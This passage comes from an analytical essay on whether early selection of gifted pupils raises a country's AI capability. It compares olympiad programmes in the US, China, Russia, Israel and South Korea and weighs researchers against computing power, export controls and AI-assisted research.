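A higher figure comes from Meta's superintelligence team, which the company recruited in 2025 with very large pay offers. That July, Das posted a spreadsheet of its 44 members, which he said came from an anonymous Meta employee. According to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*, half were from China and three-quarters had doctorates. NDTV says only that the 44 were "allegedly" working on the project.

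Even if the spreadsheet is accurate, "from China" could refer to birth, nationality or a first degree. Meta recruited about 40% of the team from OpenAI, so some members may also be on the list of GPT-5 contributors, and adding the two lists would count them twice. The leak is evidence that Chinese researchers were prominent in one hand-picked team in mid-2025, but it is poor evidence about American laboratories as a whole.

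*华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (凤凰网, 2026) offers even weaker evidence. It reports that during an OpenAI livestream in April 2026, social media users noticed that at least half of the young Asian researchers around the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, were of Chinese descent. Some of them may have grown up in California.

None of these figures shows where anyone went to secondary school. A researcher with a Chinese degree may have come through a competition class, but multiplying OpenAI's 72 by a guessed share of former competition-class pupils would produce only another guess.

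### What laboratories look for when they hire

Chinese and American laboratories have both described the people they want to hire, which helps explain how contest alumni might end up there. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that DeepSeek filled its core technical posts mostly with new graduates, and the South China Morning Post reports that the company values ability over experience. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) quotes Liang describing the team as recent graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year and a few people slightly further on.

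According to Xinmin Weekly, DeepSeek also has an unwritten rule against hiring applicants with more than eight years of work experience, and it takes those with more than five only if they are outstanding. This shortens the delay between school and frontier research. A pupil selected at 16 could be working on a leading model by 25, and Wang was an intern at DeepSeek at 21.

*How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that Liang looked for doctoral students from universities such as Peking and Tsinghua, and that many recruits had published in top journals or won awards at academic conferences. School contests are not among these criteria. Contest training could help someone meet them, but the company was choosing people for what they had done since school.

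OpenAI has been more explicit about olympiads. It ran a contest called Parameter Golf, in which entrants built the best language model they could within limits of 16 megabytes and ten minutes of training on eight specialised chips. The Decoder reports that strong entrants might get job interviews and that OpenAI planned to hire a small group of junior researchers, including students and olympiad winners. When a laboratory seeks out medallists, a high share of medallists on its staff partly reflects its recruiters' beliefs about talent, whether or not they are right.

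Personal contacts can have a similar effect. Many Chinese medallists joined Kaiming He's laboratory after he moved to MIT in 2024, according to an analysis described in xquant's *Where have the international math olympiad gold medalists ended up part five*. They may have wanted to work with a famous researcher who, like them, had done well in school contests.

OpenAI also hires people with no such record. DePue, the researcher behind Parameter Golf, dropped out of college in 2022 and learned much of his machine learning from YouTube videos, according to Inc. He now leads a research team that includes former mathematicians, neuroscientists and physicists without formal training in machine learning. His story is an anecdote, as the medallists' stories are, but it shows that at least one leading laboratory will hire people whom no early test or specialist course had picked out for AI.

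## Checking the estimate against Russia, Israel and South Korea

With only two countries to compare, almost any explanation of their standing in AI can look right. China trains more gifted teenagers than the United States, but it also has more people and more engineering graduates. The United States has more computing power and attracts more foreign researchers. Even a factor with no influence on AI will favor the country that leads in AI half the time, by chance.

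More countries make a lucky match less likely. If a factor has nothing to do with AI, the chance that it ranks n countries in the same order as their AI capability is

chance of a false match = 1 ÷ (1 × 2 × … × n)

An irrelevant factor has a 1 in 2 chance of fitting two countries and a 1 in 120 chance of fitting five. These odds apply only if the analyst chose the factor in advance. Someone who tries 50 irrelevant factors on five countries has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one that fits.

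Russia, Israel and South Korea are useful checks on the estimate because their strengths and weaknesses differ. Russia trains young mathematicians very well, but many have emigrated. Israel's best-known programme takes about 50 people a year and then employs them for six years. South Korea keeps most of its AI researchers and has large companies that fund models. All three countries would be near the frontier if early selection were enough by itself. If a country's weakest factor limits its AI capability, South Korea should do best of the three.

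### Russia: strong schools and lost mathematicians

In 1963 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov helped open a boarding school at Moscow State University for pupils of about 15 who were gifted in mathematics or physics. Similar schools opened in Leningrad (now St Petersburg), Kyiv and Novosibirsk. They took children from places with no specialised teaching, and university mathematicians taught them in their last years of school. The big cities also had specialised day schools, such as School 239 in Leningrad.

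Pupils from these schools still do very well at international olympiads. Russia came third at the 2026 IMO with four golds and two silvers, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026). ITMO University in St Petersburg reports that all 12 contestants Russia sent to the last three informatics olympiads won medals, eight of them gold. Vladislav Zhiganov, a pupil at Kolmogorov's school, had the second-highest score in the world in 2026.

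Russia has an even better record at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a newer contest in which pupils solve machine-learning problems. In August 2026 its team won for the third year running, with seven golds and a bronze, ahead of China and Poland. The AI Alliance, a Russian industry body that helps train the team, reports that the contest drew 465 pupils from 105 countries. The eight Russian medallists came from six places, not just Moscow. The overall winner, Artem Gorokhov, attends School 239, where Grigori Perelman also studied. Perelman is an IMO gold medallist whom Agarwal and colleagues mention for solving the century-old Poincaré conjecture.

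The alliance's chief executive, Valeria Vorobyova, expects pupils like these to determine the level of Russian technology within a few years, but that depends on whether they stay in Russia. Two of the nine coaches the alliance names were doing doctorates in London and Abu Dhabi.

George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) studied Soviet mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed. More than 1,000 of them, nearly a tenth of the total, moved abroad. Those who went to the United States had published more than those who stayed, so the former Soviet countries probably lost a larger share of their research than of their mathematicians. If the emigrants had been three times as productive as the others, for example, losing a tenth of the mathematicians would have meant losing a quarter of the output (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9)).

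American mathematics gained less from the arrival of Soviet mathematicians than their numbers would suggest. Borjas and Doran found that Americans who worked in the same fields as the newcomers became less productive, and that some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own work made up for this loss, but there was no sign that total output grew much. One likely reason is that universities had a limited number of posts. AI laboratories have been creating posts quickly, so a foreign researcher probably displaces fewer people there, but counting each arrival as one extra researcher may still overstate the gain.

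Many programmers left Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. At the end of that year the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, though four-fifths of them still worked for Russian companies. In 2024 the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's leading search company, sold its Russian business. The parent became Nebius, an Amsterdam-based company that rents out computing power for AI.

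Western export controls also prevent Russia from legally buying the most advanced AI chips. The bank Sber and Yandex's Russian business both build large language models, but neither is among the top 20 organisations by number of notable models in 2025 in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

Russia is therefore strong evidence that early selection is not enough. The case does much less to show which other link matters most, because after 2022 the country lost people and access to chips at the same time.

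### Israel: fifty recruits a year

Talpiot began in 1979. Two professors at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had proposed it after the 1973 Yom Kippur War exposed a gap between military research and what soldiers needed in the field. The programme takes at most 60 of about 10,000 top scorers in mathematics and physics each year, according to Israel21c's *The IDF incubator for Israel's future CEOs*. *Nurturing Future Generations*, from Israel's Ministry of Defense, puts the usual intake at 50 and adds that recruits must also show leadership.

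Recruits are about 18 when they start. They spend three years on a science degree and military training, then six more in research and other roles in the armed forces or the ministry. This solves the retention problem for nine years, but it also delays any contribution to a private laboratory, until 2035 for someone who joins in 2026.

Globes' *Study: IDF Talpiot program excels in producing entrepreneurs* (2026) reports the best figures on alumni, from a study by Omer Doron, a Talpiot graduate, and Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford University. About 25% of graduates became entrepreneurs, and about 3% founded a company worth more than $1 billion. The 3% is a share of graduates, so a single company can account for several of them. For example, three of the four founders of Wiz, the security company that Google bought for $32 billion, had been through Talpiot.

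About 9% of Talpiot graduates are professors, as are half of those who completed a doctorate, so about 18% of graduates have a doctorate. Among SMPY's top 1 in 10,000, the share was 44%. Some Talpiot graduates are still too young to have finished a doctorate, but the programme also seems to lead more people into business and defence than into research.

The study compares Talpiot graduates with Stanford MBA graduates, 0.6% of whom founded a billion-dollar company. Talpiot graduates were five times as likely to do so, but this ratio includes the selection effect. Business students are usually older, and most were never selected for ability in physics and mathematics. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place at Talpiot would be better, but many of them probably join other elite technical units, just as most pupils who miss Stuyvesant go to other exam schools.

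The effect on defence is no better known. The Ministry of Defense reports that about 10% of the 850 people who had graduated by 2013 had received prestigious security awards, but again gives no comparison group. Benny Aminov, who heads military research and development at the ministry's research directorate, told Globes that it had not studied the programme's impact on defence.

Talpiot's small intake limits how much it could add to frontier AI. If a tenth of the 500 people in ten intakes became AI researchers, and the programme caused 10–25% of their success, it would have added 5 to 13 researchers. By comparison, DeepSeek's V3 report lists about 150 technical authors.

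Israel's armed forces now train some recruits specifically for work with data and AI. The Ministry of Defense's *Tracks and Programs* lists a "Mafat AI" track among its talent schemes. Technion's *Alonim Excellence Program* describes a track under the Intelligence Corps in which students take a bachelor's and a master's degree in data science within four and a half years. Like Talpiot, Alonim combines a degree with military service, but this does not mean that Alonim or Mafat AI selects recruits the way Talpiot does.

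A draft government strategy, the Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), predicts that the United States will continue to lead in developing large models. It proposes that Israel concentrate instead on applications, supporting technologies such as chips, and AI for physical machines. According to the strategy, Israel has the most AI talent per person in the world, but this could not fully make up for the small size of its economy.

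Whether Israel leads in AI talent per person depends on the measure. Stanford HAI puts Switzerland and Singapore first for AI researchers and developers per person, and South Korea first for AI patents per person, another measure on which Israel claims the lead in its strategy. Whatever its rank, Israel is short of specialists. CTech's *Facing talent shortage* describes a 5 million shekel government scheme to bring in AI experts from abroad. The government has spent about 200 times as much on its wider AI research programme.

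### South Korea: most links fairly strong

South Korea opened its first science high school in 1983 and later added academies for the gifted, which have more freedom over what they teach. Together, the 28 schools admit roughly 2,400 pupils a year, at about age 15. That is about 0.5% of an age group, close to the 0.6% selected for China's competition classes. Pupils study advanced mathematics and science and do research projects, and some enter university a year early.

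Much of South Korea's olympiad success comes from its science high schools and academies. Five of the six members of the 2026 IMO team attended Seoul Science High School, and the sixth attended another science high school (The Asia Business Daily, *Korea Achieves Overall Sixth Place at International Mathematical Olympiad*). At the informatics olympiad, three of the four contestants came from science schools or academies (The Asia Business Daily, *All Korean Delegates Win Medals at International Olympiad in Informatics*). Selection could explain much of this, because the schools choose from the country's best pupils.

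Many of South Korea's strongest science pupils would rather become doctors. Medical schools have about 3,000 places a year, more than the science schools and academies admit in total. The academies now make pupils promise not to apply to medical school and demand that those who do repay their scholarships.

The 77% retention rate in the Carnegie Endowment count is high, but it doesn't reflect this loss because the count covers only authors at AI conferences, which leaves out people who became doctors. If 10% of would-be researchers chose medicine and 77% of the others stayed in the country, South Korea would keep 69% of the original group as researchers (0.9 × 77%). Its universities have nevertheless become stronger in AI. KAIST, a leading science university, has risen twelve places since 2022 to third in Carnegie's ranking of institutions.

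South Korea also has companies that can afford to train models, and a government that helps them. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, including LG, Naver and SK Telecom, to develop national models, and offered them computing power and data. It wanted the models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Stanford HAI counts five notable South Korean models in 2025, more than from any country except the United States and China. LG AI Research produced four of them, so South Korea's position would change greatly if LG stopped.

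The number of pupils a country selects is a poor predictor of how many notable models it produces. South Korea had one notable model for about every 480 pupils it selects each year, while China had one for about every 3,300. This does not necessarily make China's programmes seven times worse, because a laboratory that hires seven times as many people does not release seven times as many models.

### Medal tables beside a count of models

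Comparing countries' olympiad results with their numbers of notable models gives a rough check of the general claim. The 2025 IMO ranks come from SGGP's *Vietnamese students win six medals at 66th Int'l Mathematics Olympiad* (2025). For 2026, the American rank comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, Singapore's from its Ministry of Education (2026), and the United Kingdom's from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

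| | IMO 2025 | IMO 2026 | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2nd | 2nd | 50 |
| China | 1st | – | 30 |
| South Korea | 3rd | 6th | 5 |
| United Kingdom | Outside top nine | Equal 8th | 1 |
| Russia | – | 3rd | Not listed |
| Singapore | 8th | 4th | Not listed |
| Israel | 6th | – | Not listed |

The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel's sixth place at the 2025 IMO, with four golds, was its best result ever. *Israeli Students Extend Global Medal Streak With Math Olympiad Gold* (Ghermezian, 2026) reports that Israel won only one gold in 2026, though all six contestants received an award. Russia has no rank for 2025, probably because the IMO had let Russian pupils compete only as individuals since the invasion of Ukraine.

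The informatics results are similar. In 2026 Russia won two golds and two silvers, and South Korea won two golds, a silver and a bronze. Russia did slightly better than South Korea in both contests, but only South Korea appears in the count of models.

A country marked "not listed" may still have produced models, because Stanford HAI's chart covers only selected places. Their figures add up to 89, while the worldwide total is 95, so at least six models come from elsewhere or have no recorded country. Some of these could be Russian or Israeli.

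The top three teams of 2025, China, the United States and South Korea, also had the most notable models. None of the other six teams in the top nine (Poland, Japan, Israel, India, Singapore and Vietnam) is on the chart. The United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong are on the chart but were outside the top nine.

The overlap of three places is still larger than chance would produce. With 113 teams at the IMO, nine in the top group and seven places on the chart, random overlap would average about 0.6 places (9 × 7 ÷ 113). Olympiad medals and AI models do seem somewhat correlated, but large, rich countries tend to do better at olympiads and can also pay for AI models more easily.

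Pupils who competed in 2025 could not have built that year's models, so a better comparison would use results from about 10 to 20 years earlier. Those older results would not remove the difference between Russia and South Korea, because Russia came first at the IMO in 2007 and South Korea did in 2012 and 2017.

The count of models has its own weaknesses. The research group Epoch AI chooses notable models by hand, for reasons such as a technical advance or frequent citation, so a model can be notable without being close to the best in the world. Stanford HAI assigns each model to the countries where its authors' institutions are based. The United Kingdom has only one model on this count, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the count probably understates the research done in the country.

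Even perfect data on five countries could not show how much early selection contributes. Suppose AI capability depends on selection, retention, money and population, each with its own weight. An equation with these four weights and a starting level has five unknowns, so it can normally fit five countries exactly, whether or not selection matters. To estimate the weight on selection, an analyst would need many more countries, or countries that changed their programmes at different times.

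### Choosing the cases by their results

Choosing only countries that have both strong selection and success in AI is a form of selecting on the dependent variable, which means picking cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. An article about gifted education that discussed only China and South Korea would make the link between selection and AI success look almost certain, because it would leave out every country that could contradict it.

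The same error can occur within one country. Palladium's *The U.S. Can Learn From Israel's Cognitive Meritocracy* cites three Talpiot graduates who invented a sensor system for finding tunnels. The invention is evidence of their ability, but it is weak evidence of what Talpiot adds unless we know how often engineers from ordinary units produce similar inventions.

A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by discussing only Russia and Israel. Neither has a notable model on the Stanford chart, but early selection may still have increased the number of researchers from both countries, some of whom now work abroad. To avoid both mistakes, an analyst can list countries by the age and size of their talent programmes before looking at AI results, and keep every country on the list.

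## Weighing researchers against computing power and automated research

AI laboratories combine researchers, computing power, data and money. Researchers come up with ideas and use chips to test them, train the finished model and, increasingly, run AI systems that help with the research. The first section's example assumed that a researcher short of chips contributes 40% as much as a fully equipped one. To replace that guess with an estimate, an analyst has to work out how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

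Researchers need chips long before they have a model to release. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, while the other 90% went to experiments and to training that never fed directly into a public product. A laboratory with enough money can usually buy more chips, unless a government forbids the sale.

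### A formula for how far people can replace chips

Economists often describe a trade-off like this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

research effort = [s × C^r + (1 − s) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

C is the computing power available for research and L is the number of researchers, and both start at 1. The weight s is the share of research spending that goes on computing power at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is well above 1, the two replace each other easily. When it is close to 0, the laboratory needs them in nearly fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver for each lorry. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes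 C^s × L^(1−s).)

Suppose a laboratory hires 20% more researchers but adds no chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, so s is two-thirds. With an elasticity of 2.58, r is 0.61 and 1.2^0.61 is 1.118. The bracket comes to 1.039, and raising it to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.065, so research effort rises by 6.5%. With an elasticity of 0.1, r is −9, the bracket comes to 0.731 and effort rises by only 3.5%.

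| Change | Gain in research effort if σ = 2.58 | Gain if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more researchers | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% more researchers at a laboratory that has lost half its chips | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Ten times as many researchers | 218% | 4.6% |

The elasticity hardly matters when the laboratory is well equipped and the programme is small. The invented country's programme added about 1% to its researchers, and because pay is a third of the cost, this raises effort by about 0.3% on either assumption. The elasticity matters a great deal if chips are already short, or if the number of researchers grows enormously, as it could once AI systems do the work.

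Doubling research effort may also fail to double the speed of progress, because people can unknowingly duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this effect.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated each laboratory's staff numbers, pay, computing costs and computing power from 2014 to 2024. They then checked how much more computing power per person the laboratories used as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. They obtained an elasticity of 2.58, which means that laboratories can easily substitute computing power for researchers and vice versa.

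Their second model counts experiments rather than raw computing power. It assumes that researchers who want to improve a very large model have to test their ideas on something nearly as large:

number of experiments = x × research computing power ÷ computing power needed to train the model

The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. As models grew, the cost of a large experiment rose faster than wages, and pay made up a shrinking share of spending. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the standard error is between 0.18 and 0.42, so the result is consistent with zero. On this estimate, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

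Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu write that the first model shows easy substitution in every variation they tried, but the elasticity fell to 0.89 when they calculated computing costs differently. Using only data from 2020 onward gives 1.49 with a standard error of about 0.67, which is also compatible with 1. They report 27 observations, but the years they list for the four laboratories add up to 25.

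The biggest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The later estimate for the same company and year, with 90% going on experiments, implies a ratio of nine to one. An error in the ratio would affect the first elasticity only if the true ratio changed over time. In the second model, a fixed ratio means that every laboratory ran the same number of experiments every year, so the data cannot show what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu accept that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

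An analyst should therefore try the whole range from about 0 to 2.6 and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Computing power and spending in 2026

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which began shipping in 2022. Its central estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. OpenAI alone had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. The smuggling figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's total is uncertain too.

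The size of the spending gap depends on which spending is counted. American technology giants had planned to spend $610 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*, and have since raised their plans. For Chinese internet companies, Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* quotes a Goldman Sachs projection of $70 billion for data centres. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports a much larger gap in private AI investment, but its figures leave out most Chinese state funding.

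| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power since 2022, share of world total | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| Planned infrastructure spending by large technology companies, 2026 | $610 billion | $70 billion | 9 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Output of the leading chip designer, 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | 26 |

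The top row is the best guide to what researchers can use now. The bottom row, from Epoch AI's study of Huawei, compares chip industries, and Nvidia sells worldwide. The bottom row matters more for the next few years, because a shortage of advanced memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

China has slightly more of the researchers at the leading AI conference than the United States, so it has about 8.5 times less computing power for each of them. The CES formula then gives the value of one extra researcher in China, compared with one in the United States:

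relative contribution = (research effort per researcher in China ÷ the same in the United States)^(1/σ)

An extra researcher in China contributes about 65% as much as one in the United States if the elasticity is 2.58, 24% if it is 1, and almost nothing if it is 0.1. The 40% in the first section is within this range, but so are much lower figures. The calculation assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to research, and it ignores the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

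### Export controls

The United States bars sales to China of Nvidia's most advanced chips, Blackwell and Rubin. In 2026 it began to allow sales of the weaker H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds (China Money Network, *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received 10,000 H200s each (Moon, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, 2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these 20,000 chips added roughly 1% to China's total AI computing power.

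James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad and use them remotely, often in south-east Asia, but new American rules restricted this too in November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

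These export rules could matter more than any school programme. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The sale would more than double China's stock of about two million H100-equivalents.

### The argument that chips are the scarce input

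Chinese laboratory leaders say they are short of chips. Several of them spoke in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that Chinese laboratories needed most of their chips for current projects, while American ones had plenty left to explore new designs (Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*). He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20% (The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*).

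The speakers had a reason to stress the shortage. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) mentions an analyst who suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently went further at a private meeting with investors, attributing all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power, according to minutes that Zhang describes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Liang reckoned that the company was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, and that it could not afford to train a model as large as theirs even if it spent all its new funding on chips.

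Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that Liang paused a new funding round, partly out of frustration at online reports about the comments. This suggests that some of the account is genuine, but not that every figure is right. According to the minutes, DeepSeek also has a twentieth of its rivals' computing power, whereas 20,000 chips would be about 1/85 of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, or 1/43 of the half that OpenAI used for research and training.

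Evidence on how algorithms improve supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Some ideas therefore help only laboratories that can train very large models. A brilliant team with few chips may not discover these ideas and could not make full use of them if it did.

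### The argument that talent is the scarce input

DeepSeek is also the favourite example of people who think talent matters more, since a small and mostly Chinese-trained team came close to the American leaders with far fewer chips. According to Whitfill and Wu, skilled researchers could need less computing power because they can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Lin similarly said at the summit that scarcity forces Chinese teams to improve their algorithms and infrastructure.

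But an older interview with Liang by the journalist Yu describes DeepSeek as the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A follower can also learn from published work and train its models to imitate the leaders' models. Washington has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this with American models. Catching up using few chips therefore doesn't show that talent could replace chips at the frontier.

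Laboratories' behaviour, such as Meta's pay offers in 2025, is better evidence that good researchers are hard to replace. DeepSeek reportedly made investors promise not to recruit its staff or encourage them to start rival companies, according to GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026). Yet in Momentum Works' translated transcript of the same investor meeting, Liang called the shortage of AI talent temporary and said training would end it in two or three years. The shortage could be ending for competent engineers but not for the few people who know how to build a leading model.

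A shortage of money or data can also use up researchers' time. In the transcript, Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data because the company could not afford as much expert labelling as its American rivals. Some of China's best-trained people were in effect making up for the shortage, so a headcount would overstate how much they added to new ideas.

Computing power seems to limit China more than the supply of researchers does. An extra researcher is probably worth more in the United States, which has more chips per head. Growth in American computing power also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

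The BCG Henderson Institute (2026), part of a consulting firm, attributes the American lead to talent and capital. A chip shortage could still be holding China back, because the input that explains one country's lead need not be the one that limits the other.

### Whether a few exceptional people matter most

The formula treats all researchers as equally good. If a handful of them produce most of the important ideas, a programme that finds even one of that handful could matter more than you would expect from the number of researchers it finds.

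Kaiming He's work on residual networks is an obvious example, but another team might have had the same idea a few months later. Liang, by contrast, credits DeepSeek's results to "regular people" and teamwork, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. In the transcript, Liang compares open-ended research to a lucky dip, where anyone can reach in and it is unclear whether talent decides who gets a prize. This is also weak evidence, because a founder who worries about poaching has a reason not to advertise the company's stars.

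Even if exceptional people do matter most, early selection helps only if it finds them and changes what they achieve. The gain is

gain = exceptional people's share of progress × coverage × programme effect

Suppose, for illustration, that leading researchers account for half of what all researchers contribute. Olympiad medallists win about 10% of leading science prizes, and the central range for the programme effect is 10–25%. Early programmes would then account for 0.5% to 1.3% of researchers' total contribution. If frontier AI were more like pure mathematics, where olympiad medallists won 12 of 22 Fields Medals, the result would be about 3% to 7%. The lower range seems more likely because AI research involves more engineering and teamwork than pure mathematics does.

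### What AI already does in research and mathematics

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. According to Anthropic's figures, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

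More code does not mean proportionally more research. In one survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. In tests they describe, AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on a well-defined optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

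Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to try next, which were expected to be harder for AI than writing code. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

An OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO problems, and AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematics suits AI partly because computers can check proofs. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest in fields where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. This is awkward for talent programmes, because contest problems have clear answers and AI already solves them very well. The ability to solve such problems is no longer scarce, though a high score may still identify people with other useful abilities.

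### Whether human judgement becomes more or less valuable

AI researchers run on chips, so a country with more computing power can have more of them. Whitfill and Wu's model adds them to the human workforce:

research labour = people + (effective computing power for AI researchers ÷ computing power that each one needs)

Suppose a country has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 9,000 equally good AI researchers. Ten more people would increase its research labour by 0.1%, compared with 1% if it had no AI researchers. A rival with the same number of people and a seventh of the computing power could run about 1,300 AI researchers, so ten more people would add 0.4%. Extra people would therefore make a bigger proportional difference in the country with fewer chips, but that country would still have less than a quarter as much research labour as the other.

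This assumes that AI can do everything a human researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Suppose the human-only tasks take up 20% of researchers' time and AI does the rest almost instantly. Research could then go up to five times as fast, and each person who is good at the remaining tasks would support five times as much research. The value of human judgement would rise until AI learned those tasks too, and could then fall sharply.

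Researchers disagree about whether AI can exercise judgement. Liang said that AI already has enough taste and intuition but lacks the ability to keep learning. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in both AI's taste and its execution.

Most AI research still needs people to direct it. If their main job becomes choosing goals and noticing when a result is wrong, a programme would need to find pupils who will be good at that work. Nobody seems to have tested whether mathematics scores at age 12 predict this ability.

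## Building talent pipelines into a US–China forecast

A forecast of how talent programmes will affect competition between the United States and China can start from the gap between the two countries' best AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, which puts China about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

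The analyst chooses an outcome and a year, counts today's researchers, adds graduates and arrivals, and subtracts those who leave. The programme effect applies only to the pupils the programme selects. The analyst then converts the number of researchers into months and gives the result as a range.

### Choosing the outcome and the year

The gap depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Customers could already use it online on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when it was 52 days behind.

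Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out around the end of July. If no better open model appeared in the next 100 days, the gap grew to about 195 days, then fell to 64 with the November release. Journalists writing just before and just after that release could have reached opposite conclusions about whether China was catching up. Averaging the gap over a year avoids this problem.

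The measured gap between US and Chinese models also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model looked about two months behind the leaders on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which the centre fixed in advance and which included private tests. CAISI's scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solved half the time.

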